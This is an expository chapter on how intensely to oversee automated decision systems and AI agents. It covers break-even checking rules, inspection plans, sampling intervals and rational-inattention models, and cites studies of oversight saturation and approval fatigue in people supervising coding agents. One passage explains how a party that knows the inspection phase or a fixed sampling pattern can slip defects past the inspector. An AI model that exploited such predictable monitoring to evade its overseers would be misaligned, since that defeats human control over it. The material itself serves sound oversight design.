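# How closely to monitor automated decision systems: oversight intensity and the cost of attention

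## The basic trade-off: the cost of attention and the cost of missed errors

An automated decision system is software that makes or proposes decisions. Some are simple, like a formula that scores loan applications. Others are AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long computer tasks with little guidance. These systems make mistakes, so the organisations that run them usually have someone check their work. The supervisor is the person or organisation that decides how closely to watch a system, and the reviewer is the person or second system that checks individual decisions. Reviewing catches errors, but it also takes time and concentration, delays good decisions, and sometimes replaces them with worse ones. The supervisor therefore has to decide how much reviewing is enough.

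Suppose a bank manager is responsible for software that decides 10,000 loan applications a day, and must choose how many of those decisions staff should re-examine. Sometimes the software approves a borrower who will not repay, or rejects one who would have. At three minutes a file, checking everything takes 500 hours a day, a full day's work for more than 60 people, and hiring them would use up much of what the bank saved by automating. If nobody checks, the wrong decisions go through, and the bank learns of them months later from defaults and complaints.

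### What the supervisor chooses

Oversight intensity is the amount of checking a system gets, and it has four dimensions. Share is the fraction of decisions a reviewer sees. Depth is how much work goes into each review, which for a loan application might be a glance at the credit score or a call to the applicant's employer. Frequency is how often anyone looks, such as hourly or quarterly. Timing is whether the review comes before or after the decision takes effect. Reviewing a loan after it is paid out avoids making the applicant wait, but the money may be gone by then, whereas an earlier review can prevent the whole loss.

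All four draw on the same staff hours. Fifty hours is enough for 1,000 three-minute reviews or 100 half-hour ones. A manager who reports only the share can therefore mislead, because a reviewer can open every file and examine none of them properly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent, documents a subtler version of the problem. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible failure. Frequency also varies in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

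A reviewer can make two kinds of error, a miss, which lets a bad decision through, and a false alarm, which stops or flags a good one. An override replaces the system's decision with another, and overriding a good decision does damage that would not have happened without the review. Escalation means sending a decision to a human reviewer instead of letting it proceed. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats escalation as a balance between the delay and drained attention caused by interrupting someone and the risk of letting the system act alone, which is greatest where its errors are irreversible.

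A supervisor can monitor a system too lightly or too closely. Indifference is supervision so light that errors worth catching pass unexamined, including when someone approves decisions without reading them. A bank can drift into it without changing any policy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when AI agents produce more than their human overseers can keep up with. People come to trust the output, repeated requests for approval wear down their scrutiny, and review becomes a reflex. Saturation can exist long before a failure slips through, so a clean record is weak evidence against it.

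Micromanagement is supervision so close that further checks or interventions cost more than the errors they prevent, regardless of how intrusive the supervision feels. A bank might reasonably require two independent reviews of every mortgage, but requiring two for every overdraft would be excessive.

### Simon on limited calculation and scarce attention

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, spent much of his career explaining why people usually cannot work out the best course of action and follow it. The same difficulty applies to a manager trying to work out the best amount of checking.

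Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people knew their available options, could put a value on every outcome, and could calculate which option was best. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity, or that they could. He proposed a model of choice suited to the information and computing power that people actually have. This approach got the name bounded rationality two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. It holds that people decide with limited information, time and computing power, and so settle for an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

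His example was a person selling a house. The seller sets a minimum satisfactory price, say $15,000, which psychologists would call an aspiration level, and takes the first offer that meets it. Accepting $16,000 can be rational even though $25,000 would be better, because the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next and may never be offered $25,000. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search usually ends.

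The saving in effort can be enormous. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In two positions that he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 when he looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one.

In an appendix, Simon also solved the house problem exactly. The optimal acceptance price on any day equals the price the seller can expect to get by waiting, assuming the seller chooses every later acceptance price optimally. To calculate it, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in. The bank manager can similarly start by having a large share of files reviewed, count the errors, and then add or cut reviewers until losses stay within what the bank will tolerate.

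Sixteen years later, in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon (1971) turned from the limits on calculation to the limits on attention. Rabbits eat lettuce, so a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that his friends include their reading time in the cost of their newspaper, and the total alarmed them, but they didn't cancel their subscriptions.

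One of Simon's cases resembles the bank manager's. A foreign office found that its teletype machines fell behind when a lot was happening in the world, so it replaced them with much faster printers. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's comment that apparently no one had asked whether the officials, including the minister, could process the larger volume. A bank makes the same mistake if it responds to a run of bad loans by generating more alerts for the same reviewers. *Information and Attention* quotes Simon's test for any new information system, which is whether it absorbs more information, previously received by others, than it produces. A monitoring tool that spares the manager 50 files but sends 200 alerts fails this test, unless the alerts are very quick to read.

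Karl Deutsch, a political scientist and one of the two discussants at Simon's talk, broke attention into a series of operations: recognise what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out, and learn from the result. A reviewer can fail at any of these, and putting a file in front of someone does not ensure even the first. The other discussant, the economist Martin Shubik, observed that the best information system need not be the one that processes the most data. Full accounts with footnotes, for example, can make an ordinary shareholder easier to swindle. By the same reasoning, a complete log of a system's actions may help a reviewer less than a short, well-chosen summary.

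The attention cost of a check is the time and money it takes, the delay it causes, and the reviewer's capacity it uses up, which is then unavailable for the next check. A wage bill covers the reviewer's time but not the lost capacity, which Simon's argument highlights.

### When a check pays

A simple calculation of whether a single decision is worth reviewing puts the cost of attention and the cost of missed errors on the same scale.

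A review helps only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer notices. Its expected benefit is *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the error rate (the chance that the decision is wrong), *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error if there is one, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it.

Against this stands the attention cost, *c*, which the bank pays whether or not anything is wrong. There is a further cost when the decision was right, which has probability 1 − *p*. The reviewer then has some chance, *f*, of overturning it anyway, at a loss of *M*. A check pays when

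*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of the bank's decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each error caught saves $500. A review takes about three minutes at $40 an hour, so it costs $2. Reviewers also overturn 0.2% of the correct decisions they see, and each of these mistakes costs $300. The table shows the result per review, along with two variations.

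| Case (invented figures) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 1%, reviewers catch 60% | $3.00 | $2.59 | Yes |
| Error rate 0.5%, reviewers catch 60% | $1.50 | $2.60 | No |
| Error rate 1%, reviewers catch 40% | $2.00 | $2.59 | No |

Over a full day in the first case, the software makes 100 wrong decisions. Reviewing all 10,000 files catches 60 of them and saves $30,000. The reviewers' time costs $20,000, and the roughly 20 good decisions they overturn cost another $5,940. The bank gains $4,060, and 40 errors still get through. That is a thin margin for an operation of this size, and either of the changes in the table, better software or tired reviewers, would eliminate it.

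The break-even error rate is the error rate at which the expected benefit of a check equals its cost. Rearranging the inequality gives (*c* + *f·M*) / (*d·L* + *f·M*), which here is $2.60 divided by $300.60, or about 0.865%. Checks lose money below that rate, so the manager should check only above it. The break-even rate would fall below 0.09% if each caught error saved $5,000 instead of $500, and would rise to about 1.3% if reviewers caught only 40% of errors.

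When the error rate halves to 0.5%, checking every file becomes micromanagement, even though the software still makes 50 bad decisions a day, which cost the bank $25,000. Each error is as harmful as before, but errors are now too rare to justify the cost of checking every file, so the manager needs a cheaper or more selective way to find them.

The four dimensions of oversight intensity affect these quantities. Deeper review raises both *d* and *c*. Review after the event removes the delay from *c*, but lowers *L* to whatever the bank can still recover. A better display can lower *c* by itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people verify the work of AI agents. Participants found errors faster with a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with no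 meaningful effect on accuracy. This is a gain in the break-even calculation, because the same quality of review takes less time. Participants also reported more confidence, which their accuracy did not justify.

Simon would have had reservations about the calculation as a description of what managers do. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) pointed out that no one had directly observed firms equating costs and returns at the margin, and that theories of bounded rationality do not predict that they will. The lecture is still compatible with using the calculation as a tool. Simon described two practical ways to satisfice, which are to find the best answer for a simplified world or a good enough answer for a more realistic one. The break-even rule is of the first kind, and its usefulness depends on what the simplification leaves out.

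### What the rule takes as given

The manager in the example knew that the error rate was 1%, that it was the same for every file, and that reviewers would catch 60% of errors however many files they had to read, but real supervisors can't be sure of any of this.

The error rate is hard to know. Simon described this difficulty in his 1955 paper, where he wrote that the chooser "does not in general know these costs." The manager can learn the error rate only by checking, and the evidence accumulates slowly. In 1,000 reviews, reviewers who catch 60% of errors will find about six if the rate is 1% and about three if it is 0.5%. Chance alone can easily produce either count at either rate, yet checking saves more than it costs only at the higher rate.

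The number of errors found depends on both the quality of the software and the quality of the review. If reviewers find six errors in 1,000 cases, the software could have an error rate of 1% with reviewers catching 60% of errors, or an error rate of 2% with reviewers catching 30%. The expected benefit of a check is the same either way, but the remedies differ. A month with few errors found could likewise mean that the software has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading. Asking the reviewers will not settle which is true. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' confidence stayed flat from task to task while their detection of defects varied substantially. The manager is also unlikely to find a published figure for a typical catch rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on the subject is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies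 of mostly artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

Uncertainty about the error rate is a reason to do some checking. Simon noted that the pay-off from trying an option can include the information it yields. A review that costs 50 cents more than it saves by catching errors may still be worthwhile if it helps the manager discover that the error rate has doubled. Reviewing a small random sample of files can therefore make sense for a system that appears to be well below break-even, even though reviewing every file would not.

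An average error rate also hides differences between decisions. Suppose that 80 of the bank's 100 daily errors occur among 2,000 applications from self-employed people, whose income is hard to verify, and 20 among the other 8,000. The average is still 1%, and reviewing everything still gains $4,060. Reviewing only the 2,000 gains $18,848 because it avoids the $14,788 lost by reviewing the other 8,000, so most of the benefit comes from choosing which applications to review.

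That knowledge is not always available, and two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how much of it they provide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Such a gap could arise if one system's errors cluster in cases that look doubtful while the other's are scattered among cases that look routine. A supervisor who compared the two on accuracy alone would have misjudged how much staff time each needed for review.

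The third assumption, that the catch rate does not depend on workload, is probably the least realistic. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a reviewer answers more approval requests (the chapter on coding agents includes measurements). Automation complacency is monitoring a system less carefully because it has usually worked. The two can occur together, since a reviewer of good software sees many requests in a row, nearly all of which deserve approval.

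*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases its argument on this dependence, comparing two guards, which are filters that decide which of a coding agent's actions must wait for human approval. One escalates five actions a day and the other 500. The busier guard may look safer when judged by the dangerous actions it flags, but its routine escalations use up attention that reviewers need for the dangerous ones. The results come from modelling on scored data, not from observing reviewers, so they show how the mechanism works but not how strong it is in people.

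If the bank's other figures stay the same and files are chosen at random, but the catch rate falls steadily from nearly 70% when reviewers see very few files to 40% when they see all 10,000, the best workload is harder to judge from averages. At 3,000 reviews a day, reviewers catch 61% of the errors in the files they see, and the bank gains $1,368. At 6,000, they catch 52%, and the gain falls to $36. The average review still passes the break-even test, by less than a cent, so a manager who checked only the average would miss that the second 3,000 reviews lose money. They cost $7,782 and add only about 13 catches, worth $6,450, because the extra work also makes reviewers less alert on the first 3,000.

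## How often to look: factory inspection and instrument panels

Factories had to decide how much to check long before banks automated their loan decisions. A company that buys parts can test each one on arrival, or build them into its product untested and repair whatever fails. Engineers who designed cockpits and control rooms had a related problem, because a pilot can read only one dial at a time and has to choose when to look at each. Both fields developed mathematical rules for making these choices.

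### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who specialized in quality control, argued in *Out of the Crisis* that a company should often inspect either every incoming part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the rule's four assumptions: the company is deciding about one kind of part, it tests every finished product before shipping, a product fails that test if and only if the part is defective, and spare parts are available.

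Under these assumptions, Deming's rule gives the break-even point for an inspector who catches every defect and never rejects a good part. Inspection saves money when *p*, the fraction of parts that are defective, is greater than *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of inspecting one part and *L* is the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails.

Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better of inspecting all of them or none. If the company inspects a randomly chosen share *s*, its average cost per part is *s·c* + (1 − *s*)·*p·L*. This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at one end, where *s* is 0 or 1.

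Deming's manufacturing example was a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%. Each test therefore saved less than half a cent in repairs on average, and with 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In his other example, a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was only 0.1%, but that was above break-even, so the store should have checked every transaction.

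The rule depends on statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. When that holds and the company knows the probability, testing a few items reveals nothing about the rest, so the company has no reason to sample. Even so, SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process remains in control.

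Suppose the television maker changes to a supplier whose defect rate is 0.2% on nine days out of ten and 10% on the tenth. The average is 1.18%, just above break-even, so a manager who applied the rule to the average would inspect every circuit, at 30 cents each. Inspecting nothing would cost an average of 35.4 cents a circuit. A manager who could identify the bad days would inspect only on those days, at an average cost of 8.4 cents. Sampling is now worth paying for, because the manager can use a few tests to tell which kind of day it is.

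### Dodge's plan for a changing defect rate

Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, published a method in 1943 that increases inspection when defects appear and reduces it when they stop. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the procedure, which applies to items coming off a line one after another:

1. Inspect every unit until *i* units in a row are good.
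2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the units, chosen without bias.
3. At the first defective unit in the sample, go back to step 1.

(Here *f* is the sampling fraction. In the break-even formula, it was the chance of overturning a good decision.) The inspector replaces each defective unit with a good one.

With *i* = 50, *f* = 10% and a defect rate *p* of 1%, the first step lasts 65 units on average, more than 50 because any defect restarts the count. Sampling then continues until the inspector picks a defective unit. That takes an average of 1/(*f·p*) = 1,000 units, of which the inspector examines 100. Over a full cycle, the inspector examines about 165 of 1,065 units, or roughly 16%.

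At a defect rate of 5%, runs of 50 good units are rare and full inspection lasts about 240 units. Sampling then ends after only 200 more, of which the inspector examines 20. That makes 260 units out of 440, or 59%. The same reasoning gives a general formula for the average fraction inspected:

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*)

The fraction of defective units that get through is *p*(1 − *F*), shown in the last column below.

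| Defect rate before inspection | Average fraction inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46.1% | 2.16% |
| 5% | 59.1% | 2.05% |
| 10% | 95.6% | 0.44% |

The output is worst when the incoming defect rate is about 4%. Above that, the plan requires full inspection so often that a worse process produces cleaner output. Dodge called the highest outgoing defect rate the average outgoing quality limit. A buyer who can tolerate 2.2% defective can rely on this plan without knowing the incoming rate, as long as that rate is steady.

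For the erratic supplier, Dodge's plan costs about 12 cents a circuit. This assumes that the line makes many thousands of units a day, so the delay in reacting to each change hardly matters.

| Policy for the erratic supplier | Average cost per circuit |
|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | 35.4 cents |
| Inspect everything | 30.0 cents |
| Dodge's plan, *i* = 50, *f* = 10% | 12.0 cents |
| Inspect only on bad days, known in advance | 8.4 cents |

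The plan gets most of the benefit of knowing which days are bad, using only the defects that inspectors find along the way.

The delay matters when a single bad batch can do serious harm. Suppose the defect rate jumps to 5% while the inspector is sampling one unit in ten. On average, 200 units pass before the inspector finds a defective one, and nine other defective units get through in that time. About 600 units have to pass before the inspector has a 95% chance of finding one. Dodge used a similar calculation to choose *f*. He set a limit on the chance of missing a jump to an unacceptable rate over a given stretch of production, found the *f* that met it, and then chose *i* to give the required outgoing quality. Mayureesawan checked the long-run formulas by simulating production lines of 200 to 15,000 units, and found them very good approximations from 2,000 units upwards. A system that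 makes a few dozen decisions a month would take years to reach 2,000 decisions.

Hryniewicz considers the switch back to full inspection the plan's weakest point. A single stray defect triggers it, and the factory then has to find extra inspectors at once. In 1951 Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a version that returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. That version reacted slowly to a sudden drop in quality, so they added a check of the four units right after any defect.

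A 1975 plan by Belyaev is stricter. Each defect found during full inspection adds another *i* units to the run the process still has to complete. If the defect rate is 1/*i* or more, the process eventually stays in full inspection permanently. With *i* = 100, that threshold is 1%, the same as the television maker's break-even rate. Above that rate, Belyaev's plan therefore ends up inspecting every unit, as Deming's rule recommends, without anyone having to know the defect rate in advance.

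Each refinement also gives the inspector more to keep track of. Dodge preferred simple methods. In recollections published by ASQ, the American Society for Quality, he explained a proposal to use samples of five instead of four by saying that dividing by five is easier.

### How people divide their looks among dials

Unlike a production line, a dial has a reading that changes continuously, so each look tells the observer less about the current reading as time passes. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) tested a theory from communications engineering about how often people need to look. If a signal never fluctuates faster than *W* cycles per second, 2*W* evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct it. An observer therefore needs to look every two seconds at a needle whose fastest swings take four seconds,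 but only every ten seconds if they take 20.

*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes the experiment. Observers watched four voltmeters driven by random signals that fluctuated at different speeds, and pressed a button when a needle passed a set limit. The researchers recorded where the observers looked. At first the patterns varied widely, and a beginner might go round the dials clockwise. After several hours of practice, the observers looked at each dial about as often as the theory predicted. They seemed to have learned, without being aware of it, how fast each needle moved. Pilots' eye movements also fitted the theory well, and better than the pilots' own accounts of where they looked did.

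Other experiments fit the theory less well. Hamilton ran a closely related task and did not get the same result. He suggested that people behave as the theory predicts only when they are working near their limit, and that with capacity to spare they adopt conscious strategies that do worse. When Moray and two colleagues let observers control how fast the information arrived, the observers settled into looking at fixed intervals. The theory is best supported for busy, practised observers whose dials matter equally.

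It is a strong assumption that all instruments are equally important. A cabin temperature gauge may fluctuate faster than a fuel gauge, but missing a change in the fuel level is much more dangerous. Most supervisors also don't need to reconstruct the whole signal, because they mainly want to know whether it has gone out of bounds. Senders and colleagues therefore extended their theory so that the wait before the next look depended on the last reading. A needle close to its limit would be checked again sooner than one in the middle of its range. They described these extensions as untested.

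### The best interval between looks

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, brought costs into the problem. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between observations, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each one using the best information available. It uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates, before an observation is made, how much it is likely to improve the supervisor's decisions.

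Moray explains the logic for a single signal. If each observation costs *C* and the supervisor waits for a time *T* between observations, the cost per unit of time is *C*/*T*. A longer wait lowers this cost but makes the last observation a poorer guide to the signal's current value. If *V*(*T*) is the value of the information after a wait of *T*, the supervisor should choose the *T* that maximizes *V*(*T*) − *C*/*T*. With several dials, *C* can include the chance of missing something on the other dials while looking at one, which is the attention cost in Simon's sense.

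A simplified version leads to a formula that fits on one line. It leaves out much of Sheridan's model and assumes that the process drifts at random, with no tendency to return to its target. If σ² measures how fast it drifts, then the average squared error at time *t* after a check is σ²*t*. Assume too that errors cost *k* times their square per unit of time, and that each check costs *c* and brings the error back to zero. Over an interval of length *T*, the average squared error is σ²*T*/2. The total cost per unit of time is therefore

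*c*/*T* + *k*σ²*T*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*k*σ²))

For example, if a check costs $2 and *k*σ² is $0.25 per hour squared, the best interval is four hours. Quadrupling the cost of a check to $8 doubles the interval to eight hours. The interval halves if the process drifts four times as fast.

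The formula also tolerates rough estimates. With a $2 check, the total cost at the best interval is $1 an hour. Checking every two hours or every eight hours raises it to $1.25. A supervisor can misjudge the drift's speed by a factor of four and still pay only 25% more than necessary. That is reassuring because nobody is likely to know the speed precisely.

The main distortion comes from assuming that errors can grow without limit, which makes some checking always worthwhile. But many real signals fluctuate around an average. Once the last reading is old enough, the best guess is the average, and waiting longer does not make that guess worse. If looking takes enough attention, the best policy for such a signal may be never to look.

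*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) compared people's choices with the optimal strategy. Participants predicted a randomly wandering signal at their own pace. Their score combined the average penalty for sampling with the mean squared gap between the signal and their control setting, so they lost points both for looking too often and for relying on old information. Participants consistently departed from the optimal strategy in several ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose a long prediction interval even when the optimal strategy called for one, so in those cases they checked too often.

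According to Moray, the participants fell short of the optimum because they used too little information to make their predictions. Looking often may then have been partly sensible, since someone who predicts badly needs fresh readings more. Moray was more surprised that people came anywhere near the optimum, given how much they had to learn about the signal to do so.

Moray worried more about the opposite error, in which operators stop checking a source that almost never shows anything unusual, because looking at it has never led to anything. This is compatible with the over-checking in the experiment, where the signal was always moving and every look gave the participant something to use. He suggested that where operators call up readings on a screen, the computer could log which ones they had examined and remind them of any they had neglected for a long time.

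### Where the assumptions fail

All these rules assume that a look reveals any error present. That is reasonable for a voltmeter or a circuit on a test bench, but much less so for a loan application, where evidence of a mistake may not exist until the borrower defaults. Dodge's guarantee is especially vulnerable to missed defects. Suppose the defect rate is 5% and the inspector catches only 60% of the defects in the units examined. The defect rate then appears to be 3%, so the plan inspects 34% of units instead of 59%. About 4% of the output is defective, almost twice the promised limit. The plan also no longer limits the outgoing defect rate, because even full inspection misses some defects, and the number missed rises with the incoming rate.

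The rules also assume that the reviewer's performance is steady. Dodge's plan requires the most work when the process is at its worst. A tired inspector who overlooks a defect counts that unit as good, which makes it easier to reach the run of good units that ends full inspection. The chapter on automated cars covers the difficulty of staying alert through long watches, but a heavy workload can change how people check even over short periods. Moray cites research in which air traffic controllers monitored fewer details of each aircraft as the number of aircraft increased. He also describes an experiment by Tulga in which people handled several queues of tasks at once. When the load became too great, they performed worse but felt they were working less hard. Moray concluded that they had lowered their standards. A supervisor who relies on reviewers to report overload might therefore not hear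 about it when it is most severe.

Finally, Deming's and Dodge's calculations assume that the process behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that Dodge's plan guarantees a limit on outgoing defects even when the process is not in statistical control. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − *f*)/(1 + *i·f*), or 15% for *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%, about seven times the earlier figure.

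That number comes from a worst case in which what the statistician White called an "evil demon" tries to outsmart the inspector. The demon makes 50 perfect units to get through full inspection, then makes only defective ones. On average, the inspector picks the tenth of these, after nine have escaped, so nine in every 60 units are bad. Critics call this case unrealistic, and they are right about a machine that doesn't react to inspection, but the case is more relevant when a supplier knows which phase the inspection is in. If the supplier also knows that the inspector takes exactly every tenth unit, it can make the other nine defective and never be caught, which random selection prevents.

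Sampling can also prevent errors, as well as catch them, when the people being inspected can respond to it. Suppose a contractor saves $10 by skipping a step and loses $500 if an inspector finds out. Checking just over 2% of the work is enough to make skipping unprofitable, provided that the inspector always spots a skipped step and the contractor knows the odds. If the checks work, the inspector finds no skipped steps, so a manager who judged the checks by how many errors they caught would cancel them.

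*A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* (Bushman and Kanodia, 1996) studies how to design samples when the main purpose is deterrence. It shows how to calculate the gain from more sampling and weigh it against the cost, and finds that the optimal sample shrinks as the target rate falls. If the target is a defect rate, one plausible reason is that a low target makes carelessness easier to detect. In a sample of 100 units, a contractor meeting a 5% target would average five defects, so seven would be weak evidence of carelessness. A contractor meeting a 0.1% target would usually have none, so two would be strong evidence.

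How much of this applies to an automated decision system depends on who or what can react to the checks. A fixed scoring formula gives the same answer whether or not anyone will review it, so checking it can only catch errors. But the company that maintains the formula can respond to the prospect of an audit, so a bank that reviews a random sample of the formula's decisions may get more careful maintenance as well as a count of the mistakes.

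## The rationally inattentive supervisor: a model of when to stop checking

The inspection rules in the previous chapter assume that an inspector either makes a check or doesn't, at a fixed cost. But someone reading a loan file also chooses how closely to read it, and the number of errors caught depends on that choice. Rational inattention is an economic model in which a person chooses how much information to process, and processing it has a cost. In this model, the supervisor chooses the catch rate, which the break-even rule took as given.

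### Putting a price on attention

The economist Christopher Sims introduced the rational inattention model in 2003. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023) surveys later research and opens with Simon's remark about the poverty of attention. In these models, information is freely available, and the only burden on the person is processing it.

A price needs a unit, and Sims took his from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision that is wrong with probability *p*, entropy is

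*H*(*p*) = −*p*·ln *p* − (1 − *p*)·ln(1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and nobody can do better than guess, 0.20 when *p* is 5%, and zero when the answer is certain. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy from before the supervisor looks to when the supervisor acts. A supervisor who accepts every decision, whatever the file contains, has used no information, so the mutual information is zero. One who overrides every wrong decision and no others has removed all the uncertainty, which is 0.20 units per decision at a 5% error rate.

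The model deducts λ (lambda) from the supervisor's payoff for each unit of information the supervisor takes in. A tired reviewer with a confusing log has a higher λ than a rested one with a clear summary. Sims's 2003 paper used a fixed limit on information instead of this deduction, but for a single decision the two versions lead to the same behaviour.

The supervisor wants the highest expected payoff after subtracting the attention cost. In 2015 Matějka and McKay worked out the strategy that achieves this. If *U*(*a*, *x*) is the payoff from action *a* in situation *x*, the probability of taking that action in that situation is

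P(*a* | *x*) = P(*a*)·e^(*U*(*a*,*x*)/λ) / Σ P(*b*)·e^(*U*(*b*,*x*)/λ)

where P(*a*) is how often the supervisor takes action *a* overall, and the sum runs over every available action *b*.

P(*a*) works like a habit. When attention takes little effort, the supervisor's choice depends mainly on the payoffs, and she nearly always picks the better action. When attention takes a lot of effort, the choice depends mainly on the habit, and she does much the same thing whatever is in the file. Mistakes are random but more common in close cases. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer assessing applicants rarely turns away an outstanding one or hires a terrible one, but often errs on borderline ones.

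### When to accept everything unread

Suppose that accepting a wrong decision causes a loss of *L* = 4, overriding a right one causes a loss of *M* = 1, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. The supervisor reads the files personally. If the error rate is *p*, someone who never read a file would lose an average of 4*p* per decision by accepting everything and 1 − *p* by overriding everything. These losses are equal at an error rate of 20%, so this person would accept everything below that rate and override everything above it.

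A supervisor who can read follows the choice rule. If *q* is the share of all decisions that the supervisor overrides, the rule gives

P(override | wrong) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)·e^(−*L*/λ))

P(override | right) = *q*·e^(−*M*/λ) / (*q*·e^(−*M*/λ) + 1 − *q*)

Weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*, these two probabilities have to add up to *q*. Solving that equation gives

*q* = *p* / (1 − e^(−*M*/λ)) − (1 − *p*) / (e^(*L*/λ) − 1)

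A share cannot be negative. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the supervisor overrides nothing and so has no reason to read. Rearranging gives the condition for accepting everything unread:

*p*·e^(*L*/λ) + (1 − *p*)·e^(−*M*/λ) ≤ 1

With λ = 1, e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁻¹ is about 0.37. The condition becomes 54.6*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, which holds when *p* is below about 1.2%. At the other extreme, *q* reaches 1 and the supervisor overrides every decision without reading it. This requires *p*·e^(−*L*/λ) + (1 − *p*)·e^(*M*/λ) ≤ 1, which holds when *p* is above about 64%. A supervisor in that position should probably stop using the system.

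| Price of attention, λ | Accept everything unread below | Override everything unread above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 64% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 43% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 31% |

As reading takes more effort, the range of rates at which it is worthwhile narrows toward 20%, the rate at which a supervisor who read nothing would be undecided. The range never disappears in the model, because the supervisor can use tiny amounts of attention. Real checks take some minimum effort, such as opening the file, so in practice the range can disappear.

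At an error rate of 5% with λ = 1, a supervisor who reads nothing loses 200 per 1,000 decisions. A supervisor who reads each file until certain prevents every mistake but loses 199 in attention, which is hardly any better. The best strategy is to read with moderate care, which catches 39 of the 50 wrong decisions, misses 11, and overrides 22 good ones. The loss is then 66 from mistakes and 99 from attention, for a total of 165.

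Some inattention is therefore optimal for the person who bears the attention cost. If λ rises to 2 and the error rate stays at 5%, the best policy is to read nothing. An observer could not tell this supervisor from an indifferent one, because both approve every file without reading it.

The same calculation shows what happens as the software improves, here with λ = 1 and 1,000 decisions.

| Error rate | Wrong decisions | Caught | Missed | Good decisions overridden |
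|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 51 |
| 5% | 50 | 39 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.5% | 15 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1.5%, slightly more errors get through, because the supervisor catches 23% of them instead of 90%. The supervisor is still better off, because they read much less and override far fewer good decisions. In the first three rows, about 1.2% of accepted decisions are wrong, which is the error rate at which reading stops being worthwhile. The supervisor reads just enough to bring the remaining risk down to that level, so better software reduces the attention needed without making the accepted decisions more reliable.

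This policy may be a bad one for the organisation if someone else does the reading. Suppose a hired reviewer feels only a quarter of the bank's losses, so that *L* is 1 and *M* is 0.25, but bears the whole attention cost, with λ = 1. This reviewer reads nothing at error rates below 11.4%. If the bank counted its full losses against the same attention cost, it would want some reading at any rate above 1.2%. Between those two rates, unread approval suits the reviewer and costs the bank money. (The next chapter discusses paying reviewers to stay alert.)

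In the model, information is also valuable only for the decision at hand. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a person choosing between two actions needs to know which is better, and that learning how much better is wasted effort. But a supervisor who also has to get the software repaired needs to know what went wrong.

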